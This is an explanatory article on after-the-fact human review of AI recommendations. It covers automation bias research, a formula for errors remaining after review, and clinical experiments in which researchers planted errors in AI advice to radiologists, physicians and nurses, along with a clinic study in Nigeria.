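# Can people check an AI recommendation after it has been made?

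## What a reviewer can check once the recommendation exists

In after-the-fact review, a person checks a finished AI recommendation without having seen how the system produced it. Hospitals, courts and benefit offices use such checks to stop mistakes before they affect patients, defendants or claimants. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including uses in health care and law enforcement. In-Mind's article on that requirement, *Human oversight of AI*, describes a hospital where an AI tool called DocBot drafts treatment plans and a doctor reviews each one and may change it. The doctor has the plan, the patient's record and perhaps a few sentences of explanation from the tool, and needs to sign the plan while other patients wait.

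### Four ways to check

The doctor could write a treatment plan from scratch and compare it with DocBot's. That requires the evidence DocBot had, the skill to write a plan, and roughly the time the task took before the hospital had the tool. A hospital that bought the tool because it was short of doctors will seldom have that time. The comparison works best if the doctor decides before reading DocBot's plan, because reading it first would influence the doctor's own. If the two plans differ, the doctor still has to find out which one is wrong. In-Mind supposes that DocBot is right in 90% of cases and doctors in 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, then among 1,000 patients only the doctor will be right in 80 cases and only DocBot in 180. A doctor who always preferred their own plan would make 200 errors, compared with 100 from following DocBot.

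Reading the tool's stated reasons is quicker, but many systems give only a score or a label. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations improve joint decisions only as far as they let a person verify the recommendation, and that most do not. One of the most common kinds lists how much each input, such as age or blood pressure, influenced the output. Such a list may expose an absurd influence, but it usually doesn't show whether the recommendation is right. Written reasons from a language model can be persuasive and false. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), which compared model-written explanations with retrieved passages as aids to fact-checking, warns of this in its subtitle, "Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the worry that fluent prose conveys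 more confidence than the output deserves, though none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

If the plan rests on a guideline or a laboratory result, the doctor can open that document and read it. This works only if the source exists, the reviewer can get access to it, and it supports the statement attached to it. A citation alone does not guarantee this. Tracing sources fails when a system computes a score from hundreds of data points with no document behind any of them, or when nobody kept the records. Missing records are common even in computer science, where keeping them is easy. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research tasks. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% had the random seeds or execution traces available that an outsider needs to reproduce a run.

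Finally, a reviewer can wait to see whether the patient recovers. Outcomes are good evidence when they arrive soon and clearly result from the decision. But they often arrive late and are hard to attribute to the decision, since a patient may get better despite a poor plan. Waiting also doesn't help that patient, although the hospital can learn from it how often the tool errs. In some settings, the decision prevents anyone from observing the relevant outcome. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, for example, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

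### Automation bias

A reviewer may have good evidence and still not use it. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated recommendation more weight than the available evidence warrants, and research on it began in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the instruments were always right.

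When the aid gave a false instruction that the instruments contradicted, the students followed it about 65% of the time, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Acting on a wrong recommendation is called a commission error. Missing a problem because the system did not flag it is an omission error. When the aid did not flag an event that the instruments showed, students missed it 41% of the time, while those working without an aid missed 3% of the same events. Students still did better overall with the aid, averaging about 89 correct responses across all 100 events, compared with 84 without it, according to Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on this research.

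Skitka also tested remedies on 144 more students. Adding a second crew member, telling students they must verify what the aid told them, and displaying the word "Verify" on the screen made no measurable difference. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 out of six under ordinary training to 2.59, but left omission errors unchanged.

Later reviews disagree somewhat about how far training helps. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that automation bias affects experts and novices, individuals and teams, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 health care papers, selected from 13,821, in *Automation bias* (2011). They list training among the ways to reduce the bias, along with making users accountable and presenting information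 instead of a recommendation. Both reviews can be right if training reduces the bias without removing it, as it did for Skitka's commission errors. A more recent review, Romeo and Conti's *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (2025), covers 35 studies.

Bias is a tendency and is hard to observe outside a laboratory, so researchers usually count its results. Overreliance means accepting recommendations that are wrong, and underreliance means rejecting recommendations that are right. Neither is proof of bias. A doctor who accepts a wrong plan because nothing in the patient's record contradicted it has overrelied, despite weighing the evidence well. Skitka and her colleagues could tell biased errors from reasonable ones because their simulator had instruments that never erred, but hospitals have no such instruments. Omission errors are even harder for a reviewer to catch, because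 when the tool raises no alarm there may be no recommendation to review.

### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the time and effort of checking whether a recommendation is right, mostly without noticing, against the effort of doing the task alone and against simply agreeing, which takes no effort. If checking an explanation is about as much work as doing the task, many people will skip the check.

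In five studies with 731 participants, people solved mazes with a simulated AI that recommended an exit, sometimes with an explanation. On easy mazes, the explanation made no difference to overreliance, meaning acceptance of the AI's wrong answers. On harder mazes, participants who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw only the recommendation. Explanations that were easier to read reduced overreliance further, and so did higher pay for correct answers.

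A marked route through a maze is unusually easy to check, because following it takes moments, while finding it takes a long search. Fok and Weld observe that the tasks in which explanations have let people verify an answer are also much easier to check than to solve. Formal mathematics is the extreme case, since a program called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof mechanically, however long the proof took to find. A treatment plan is harder to check because, to judge whether it suits the patient, the doctor must weigh much of the same evidence needed to write it.

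People may not perform a check even when it is easy. Skitka's students only needed to glance at a gauge, but they also had a joystick task that never paused. In Parasuraman and Manzey's account, which centers on attention, people monitor automation worst when other work competes for their attention. By that account, a doctor with a full waiting room is more like the students in the simulator than the participants in the maze study.

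### An experiment with 2,784 reviewers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites, as evidence of automation bias, a large randomised experiment in which participants were less likely to correct erroneous AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. This is accurate, but another result in the original paper changes the finding's practical meaning.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table, a value that was correct "according to the AI", and the rules for deciding whether the value was correct. The researchers had written the AI's supposed suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors. Everyone saw the same ten tables. The researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong value.

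Some participants, chosen at random, only had to mark wrong values as wrong, while the others also had to type in the right ones. As expected, those who had to type corrections accepted more wrong values. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. (Accuracy did not differ in a statistical model that adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics.) The extra work seems to have made people less likely to reject values, whether right or wrong.

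How often participants caught an error depended heavily on its type. They corrected 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category. They corrected 31% of mistakes when spotting them required understanding the reporting rules. On one table, 79% of participants rejected a correct suggestion that took specialist knowledge to confirm. The source was on the screen every time, so seeing a source is evidently of limited use to a reviewer who does not know how to read it.

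That may also explain why money did not help here, although it had in the mazes. Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a 75 pence bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth, and found no meaningful effect. The sum may have been too small, or people may already have been doing as well as they could. Attitudes mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who viewed AI favourably let more errors through.

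The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show whether reviewing them was better than reading the tables afresh. It does show that reviewing the suggestions was more accurate than accepting them all, which would have given 43% accuracy on the scored tables. But four in seven suggestions were wrong, which left reviewers a lot of room to improve on them. Reviewers would have much less room to improve on a reasonably good system.

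### How many errors remain after review

Three rates settle the matter. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects) and f the false override rate (the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer wrongly changes). The share of recommendations that are wrong after review is then

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term counts the errors the reviewer misses, and the second counts the errors the reviewer introduces. The formula assumes that a reviewer who catches an error also corrects it. A doctor who sees that a plan is wrong but replaces it with another wrong plan has not reduced the count.

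Among 1,000 recommendations with e = 10%, c = 40% and f = 5%, the AI gets 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects 40 of these and misses 60. The reviewer also changes 5% of the 900 correct recommendations, which adds 45 errors. That leaves 105 errors, compared with 100 without review.

Review reduces errors only when the reviewer corrects more than he or she introduces, that is, when ec is greater than (1 − e)f. Rearranged, the catch rate has to exceed f(1 − e)/e. In the example that is 45%. At exactly 45% the corrections and the new errors cancel out, and at 60% the total falls to 85. The threshold climbs steeply as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to spoil:

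| AI's error rate | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | New errors if f = 5% | Catch rate that review must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| 5% | 50 | 47.5 | 95% |
| 2% | 20 | 49 | impossible |

With a false override rate of 5%, even a reviewer who catches every error makes the results worse once the AI's error rate drops below about 4.8%. The remedy then has to be reducing false overrides. At an error rate of 10%, lowering the false override rate by one percentage point improves results as much as raising the catch rate by nine points. A small obstacle that discourages weak objections, such as the typing requirement, could therefore do more good in an ordinary office than it did in the experiment, provided people behaved the same way there.

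The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. If a missed error did three times the harm of an introduced one, the 40 corrections in the example would outweigh the 45 new errors. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables. At that pace, 1,000 checks take more than 13 hours, or 20 minutes for each of the 40 errors caught. If an office reviews only a sample, the formula applies to that sample, and the unreviewed cases keep the AI's original error rate.

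All three rates also depend on who decides what the right answer is. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people classified medical images with and without AI help. The help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when measured against the dataset's original labels. The researchers then scored the same people against an independent standard set by radiologists. On the 27 images that were unambiguous by that standard, accuracy rose from 78.4% without AI to 80.8% with it, about half the original gain. The risk of a misleading score is greatest when the AI system has learned from the same labels used as the answer key, because a reviewer who accepts an error the system learned from those labels is marked correct.

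## Clinicians given wrong answers: mammograms, diagnoses and drafted messages

Researchers who plant errors in recommendations know which ones are wrong, so they can count how many a clinician corrects. They have done this with medical images, written diagnoses and AI-drafted replies to patients. The clinicians usually had the relevant evidence in front of them but still left many of the errors uncorrected.

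### Mammograms with invented suggestions

In the best-known of these experiments, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose a grade to show beside each image and presented it as an AI system's suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first ten suggestions were correct and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

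Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right, and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for moderately experienced radiologists were 81.3% and 24.8%. For very experienced radiologists they were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even this group corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions.

Over the last 40 images, the invented system was wrong 30% of the time. The very experienced group changed 17.7% of the right suggestions to wrong ones. By the formula in the previous section, a reviewer who does that has to correct more than 41% of the wrong suggestions to reduce errors. About 29% of that group's final grades would be wrong, compared with 30% for someone who accepted every suggestion and about 38% for the inexperienced group.

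These percentages come from different sets of images, one with right suggestions and one with wrong ones. They don't show how the same radiologists would have graded the 12 images with wrong suggestions if they had seen no suggestion. Some of those images may have been harder to grade, in which case bad advice accounts for only part of the drop.

A radiologist can follow a wrong label even with the whole image on the screen. A mammogram has no gauge to check quickly, so checking a grade means reading the whole image again with the suggestion already in view. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. According to Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance*, Dratsch added that screening mammograms may be especially prone to this bias because reading them is repetitive.

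A later eye-tracking study suggests that radiologists also search less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at fewer points, and for less time. Some of them probably never looked properly at the cancer, rather than seeing it and deferring to the AI. Prompts also slowed reading, from 25 seconds for cases with none to 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

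Hospitals can draw only limited conclusions from Dratsch's experiment because the AI system was invented. The researchers chose its errors, which need not resemble those of a real product. The high error rate could also bias the result in either direction. Frequent errors give an alert reader more chances to grow suspicious, so radiologists might catch a smaller share of the errors from a system that is wrong once in 100 images. But a radiologist who had worked for a month with a system as bad as this one would presumably have stopped relying on it.

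Real screening programmes have had better results. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common. An AI system can therefore badly mislead radiologists on the images it gets wrong and still do good overall, if it gets few images wrong.

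### Eardrums, brain scans and skin

Unlike the mammogram study, *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) also measured how accurate participants were without AI advice. In the study, 259 Swedish primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed each of 21 eardrum photographs alone, then again with advice from a fictitious AI. The advice was wrong for three images, and accuracy on these images fell from 41% to 25%. Participants abandoned 174 of the 322 answers on these images that were right at first.

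On the other 18 images, accuracy rose from 67% to 83%. With assistance, accuracy was 58 points lower on the three images with wrong advice (25%) than on the other 18 (83%). That gap overstates the harm of the wrong advice, because the three images were hard to begin with. Accuracy on them fell 16 points from the unaided answers. Physicians with at least 11 years of experience started from a higher level on those three images than students did, but their accuracy fell about as much, from 56% to 36%, compared with 35% to 17% for students. Participants saw every image twice in quick succession, so a second look may explain some of the changes.

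Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers and 20 brain scans. On some scans, the AI marked harmless anatomy as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks. Each group was small, and experts may find it easier to dismiss a false alarm at a marked spot than a wrong grade for a whole breast.

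Wrong advice changed far fewer answers in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assisted assessments, the experts moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. In 38 of the 560, or about 7%, this changed a right answer to a wrong one. Time pressure did not change that rate, though it seemed to make the experts' estimates less accurate.

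Some clinicians barely use the advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge 24 images of skin lesions. They rated each lesion on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", saw the AI's rating, and could then change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was right about 80% of the time, and had it give wrong ratings for five images.

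When the AI was wrong, dermatologists who had been right at first kept their answer 85.6% of the time, but when the AI was right, those who had been wrong switched only 10% of the time. Their average accuracy rose from 63% to 65%, while copying the AI on every image would have scored 79%. The scoring was strict, since it counted answers near the middle of the slider as wrong, but the dermatologists were still reluctant to change their answers, moving on average only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's position.

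General practitioners assessing skin lesions behaved very differently. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 of them used a fictitious diagnostic tool, and only 10% disagreed with it when it was wrong. Those who knew some dermatology did better. The two experiments differ in other ways, but it makes sense that a specialist with a firm opinion about a lesion is harder both to mislead and to help.

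Three of these studies published enough detail to fill in the formula. The "not followed" column includes cases where the clinician was wrong from the start and stayed wrong.

| Reviewers | AI wrong | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice not followed | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 30% | 20% | 20% | 38% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 30% | 46% | 18% | 29% |
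| Primary care physicians and students (Hedman and colleagues) | 14% | 25% | 17% | 25% |
| Dermatologists (Küper and colleagues) | 21% | 44% | 30% | 35% |

Only the very experienced radiologists did better than they would have by accepting all of the AI's advice, and only by about one point. The dermatologists corrected nearly as large a share of the wrong advice as those radiologists did, but scored 14 points worse than the AI alone because they ignored so much correct advice. A hospital that measured only how often its staff caught errors would have rated the dermatologists among the best reviewers in the table.

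### Diagnoses from a chatbot

A chatbot can give reasons for its diagnosis, and a physician can test them against the case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this situation in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

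Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group had written them. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. About 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

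Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, physicians lost about 23 points per flawed case. The course evidently did not fully protect them from the errors. Whether it helped at all is unknown, because everyone in the trial had taken it.

Nurses did no better in a recent pilot study. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and 9 physicians to each accept or reject 21 recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. Participants rejected 16.5% of the right recommendations and accepted half of the wrong ones, even though they reported trusting the wrong ones less. They made these errors despite learning after every case whether they had been correct, which clinicians seldom do in practice.

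Because more than half of the recommendations were wrong, reviewing them still reduced mistakes, with 34% of decisions wrong compared with 52% for accepting everything. But if the same people reviewed 1,000 recommendations from a system that was wrong 10% of the time, they would reject 50 of the 100 wrong ones and about 148 of the 900 right ones. Even if they caught all 100 errors, that many false rejections would leave more mistakes than accepting everything.

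Physicians can also fail to benefit from a chatbot that is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### Would a colleague's wrong advice have done the same?

In a reply to the 2025 trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that its result showed the effect of wrong information in general. A physician who reads a confident but mistaken opinion will do worse than one who reads a correct opinion, whoever wrote it. On this view, the trial's design could not test whether automation bias, the cause named in its title, was responsible.

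The objection is sound, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT. To separate the two explanations, the trial needed another group that received the same wrong text with a colleague named as its author. If those physicians did just as badly, the harm would come from the content. If they did better, the extra harm in the ChatGPT group would come from deference to a machine. A group given no advice would show how much the wrong advice lowered physicians' performance.

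Gaube and colleagues had already run a similar experiment, as *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes. People wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it carried. That supports Zwaan and her colleagues, although changing the label tests only the effect of what readers believe about the source. A chatbot differs from a colleague in other ways, such as offering an opinion on every case, usually in the same assured tone.

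The dispute matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Whichever explanation is right, the physicians in Qazi's trial did worse with flawed advice, and a hospital's physicians would too. But if the content of the advice is to blame, a warning that "AI can make mistakes" addresses the wrong problem. A quick way for physicians to test the claim itself would be better.

### Replies drafted for patients

Many American clinics use language models to draft replies to patients' online messages. A clinician reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it. Biro and colleagues tested this arrangement in 2025 with 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area. Each physician handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts, and four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors. One draft misspelt the name of a medicine,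 and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth misidentified a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested whether 20 physicians would catch the errors in four flawed AI-drafted messages. At least 13 physicians missed each error. On average, a physician missed the errors in two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. Afterwards, 90% of the participants agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

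These physicians had the patient's message, the draft and their own medical knowledge, which was enough to catch at least the clot and the ketoacidosis. But the draft changed their task from answering a patient to approving a text, and a draft can read well even when it is a bad answer. Most of the drafts were fine, and Biro and colleagues suggest that a run of good ones may have made the physicians less attentive.

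The experiment probably exaggerates the risk in one respect, because in practice clinicians don't use most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health workers in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. Clinicians also seem to discard the weaker drafts, a form of review that Biro's error counts don't capture. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker found an average of 0.27 errors in the drafts that clinicians had used, compared with 0.69 in all drafts.

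Review also takes time. The New York system wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, so staff had extra text to read even when they sent no reply. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which access to drafts lengthened reading time, left reply time unchanged and made the replies longer. In another study it covers, which used invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. A clinic with drafts like those could not safely save time by reading them less carefully.

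### Noticing what is missing

The ketoacidosis draft was dangerous because of what it left out, and only five of the 20 physicians caught the omission. An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because there is nothing in the text to doubt. The reviewer has to work out independently what the text should contain and then notice that it isn't there. For a message about a sick child, this means reading the mother's description and asking which emergencies would fit it, as if no draft existed. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails* also makes the point that to find omissions, busy clinicians have to go beyond replying and apply a checklist they haven't been given.

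Biro's results do not show this difference, however. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, note that the physicians in that study caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of the time. The study included only four errors, which is too few to settle the matter. The outdated vaccine advice may also have been hard to spot because a physician had to know that the guidance had changed.

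Other studies suggest that a reviewer's chance of catching an omission depends on how much help they have. Fox and colleagues cite one in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found about half of the omissions. In another, radiologists caught an average of 62% of missing words when the rest of the report showed that something was missing, and individual scores ranged from 42% to 92%.

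Omissions are common in the notes that AI "scribes" write from recorded consultations. In three audits that Fox and colleagues cite, they made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. The clinician who checks such a note has the advantage of having been in the room. *For the record*, a review of such tools by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is far better than any result in the experiments with planted errors. However, in a simulation that the review also cites, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note.

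Fox and colleagues tested whether language models could do the checking. They made pairs of notes, identical except that one had a fact removed, added or altered, and asked a model to score both against the transcript. When the flawed note had an added or altered fact, the models gave it the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on how the researchers set up the check. When the flawed note had a fact missing, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

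Rewording the instructions made little difference. It helped to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which replaces the open question of whether anything is missing with a series of small questions that have definite answers. Even so, the most sensitive version flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, and 6% of the sound ones. A clinician could work the same way, but writing the list takes much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

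### Explanations, withheld answers and deciding first

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong AI advice. They used case descriptions and a systematically biased AI model, and some clinicians also saw an image highlighting the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the biased recommendations reduced the clinicians' accuracy and that the images did not remove the harm. A highlighted patch, like a list of influential inputs, doesn't show whether the diagnosis is right.

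Another option is for the AI to withhold its answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on cases that the AI got wrong. Clinicians diagnosed 63% of these cases correctly when working alone, 53% when they saw the AI's wrong recommendations, and 62% when the system withheld its uncertain answers. But clinicians also missed more of the patients' conditions when answers were withheld. Perhaps they took a withheld answer to mean that nothing was wrong, which would be an omission error like those Skitka's students made in the flight simulator. A system that withholds an answer should at least make clear that it did so because it was unsure.

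Asking the reviewer to decide before seeing the AI's answer has more support, though mostly from outside medicine. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues had people judge the nutrition of meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation immediately, but participants liked them less.

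Clinicians who decide before seeing an AI's answer have differed widely in how often they then adopt it. Küper's dermatologists ignored nearly everything the AI told them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 written questions each. The physicians then saw the answer and sources from a retrieval-based tool, which searches documents and uses a language model to write an answer from them. When a physician's first answer was wrong and the tool's was right, the physician adopted the tool's answer 64% of the time, compared with 10% in Küper's study. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 answers and changed 23 from right to wrong.

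Neither experiment varied the order, so neither can show what deciding first contributed. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. Deciding first also loses most of the time the AI was meant to save.

Sources that seem to support a wrong answer can also give careful readers a plausible reason to abandon a correct one. In Chanda's study, physicians rated whether each source supported the tool's answer. When the tool was wrong and the physician had the right answer, the physician kept it in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the tool, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These numbers are small, and the difference may partly reflect physicians who already found the tool's answer convincing and so read the source generously.

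### Traffic lights from other models

The group behind the 2025 trial later tested a remedy that takes the physician almost no time. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to set expectations, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light.

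The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true gain could be slight or quite large (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points). Because the physicians saw both cues together, the trial can't show which of them helped.

The researchers set the traffic light by averaging the ratings of three other language models, without using human ratings or records of how patients had fared. A physician who looked harder at a recommendation because the light was red was therefore relying on a second automated check. That may still be worthwhile, since the light can direct the physician's attention to the doubtful cases. But the light can also be wrong, and a green light beside a wrong diagnosis could do the same harm as the apparently supportive sources in Chanda's study.

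The planted errors probably make this remedy look more effective than it is. The researchers inserted the mistakes on purpose, so the three other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on much of the same text may make it too, and then the light will be green. A harder test would use the chatbot's natural errors and report separately how physicians performed when the light was wrong.

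Omissions are probably another weakness, because the language models in Fox's experiments detected them poorly. A light based on the same kind of check could well have been green beside the reply that mistook a child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug, because each sentence about stomach bugs may have been true.

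## Clinics in Nigeria and Kenya: reviewing the records afterwards

Unlike the researchers who planted errors in the experiments, staff at a working clinic don't know which AI recommendations are wrong. To find out whether their AI tool gives good advice, they will usually give some records to an expert, who judges the diagnosis and treatment from what the clinician wrote, without meeting the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, compared such judgments with the opinions of physicians who had examined the same patients.

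### Two plans for every patient

The study took place in the first half of 2025 at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each patient first saw a community health extension worker. These workers have a three-year diploma and may be the main people treating patients in understaffed public clinics. The health worker wrote a note with the patient's symptoms, a diagnosis and a plan for tests and treatment. A language model, instructed to respond as a supervising physician, commented on the note, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician examined the patient afresh and provided the treatment, and nobody acted on either version of the note.

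Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms, even if the physician had not ordered them. After the results came in, the physician rated both versions of the health worker's note without being told which one had followed the AI's feedback.

The study covered 660 visits, but the researchers used ratings only from the last 491. Before those, a software error had always put the original version first. Physicians tended to judge whichever version they read first more harshly, so the error would have biased the ratings in the AI's favor.

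After reading the AI's feedback, health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. After 95% of visits, they said that the AI had helped them provide better care. They reported an AI error in only 0.5% of visits, perhaps because they had to write an explanation for each error they reported. When they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered the question agreed that the feedback had contained errors.

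The on-site physicians saw little improvement. They found something wrong with the treatment in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The share of plans that omitted a medicine the patient needed fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%. But the revised plans included more tests that the physicians considered useless, about 10 per 100 patients compared with 8.

The laboratory results were no more encouraging. The revised plans dropped a net 22 malaria tests for patients without malaria and one for a patient who had it. For that patient, the AI had advised confirming a positive test before treating, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug. The revised plans also added 23 anaemia tests for patients who were not anaemic. Of the 49 anaemic patients, the original plans missed 45 and the revised plans missed 44.

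The on-site physicians had also ordered the test for only four of those 49, so their judgement is an imperfect standard too. They knew more about each patient than anyone reading a note, but they could overlook the same things as the health workers.

### Why the readers disagreed with the physicians on site

Three academic physicians from Kano then reviewed the notes for 59 of the patients. Two of them read each case, without knowing which version had followed the AI's feedback. The researchers had picked cases in which the on-site physician rated the original plan as especially harmful or the two versions as very different, so these were not typical visits. The table compares the Kano physicians' ratings with the on-site physicians' ratings of the same patients.

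| | Academic physicians: original plan | Change after AI feedback | On-site physicians: original plan | Change after AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any treatment error | 63% | −16 points | 93% | −4 points |
| Risk of short-term harm | 50% | −13 points | 91% | −5 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20% | −8 points | 47% | −7 points |

The three changes in the academic physicians' ratings are all too large to attribute to chance. The changes in the on-site physicians' ratings could all be due to chance, but with so few patients, those ratings could also be consistent with a sizeable improvement. The two groups disagreed most clearly about which version of the plan would do less harm. The academic physicians chose the revised plan much more often than the original, while the on-site physicians chose the original slightly more often. The two groups agreed on whether a plan risked short-term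 harm barely more often than they would have by chance.

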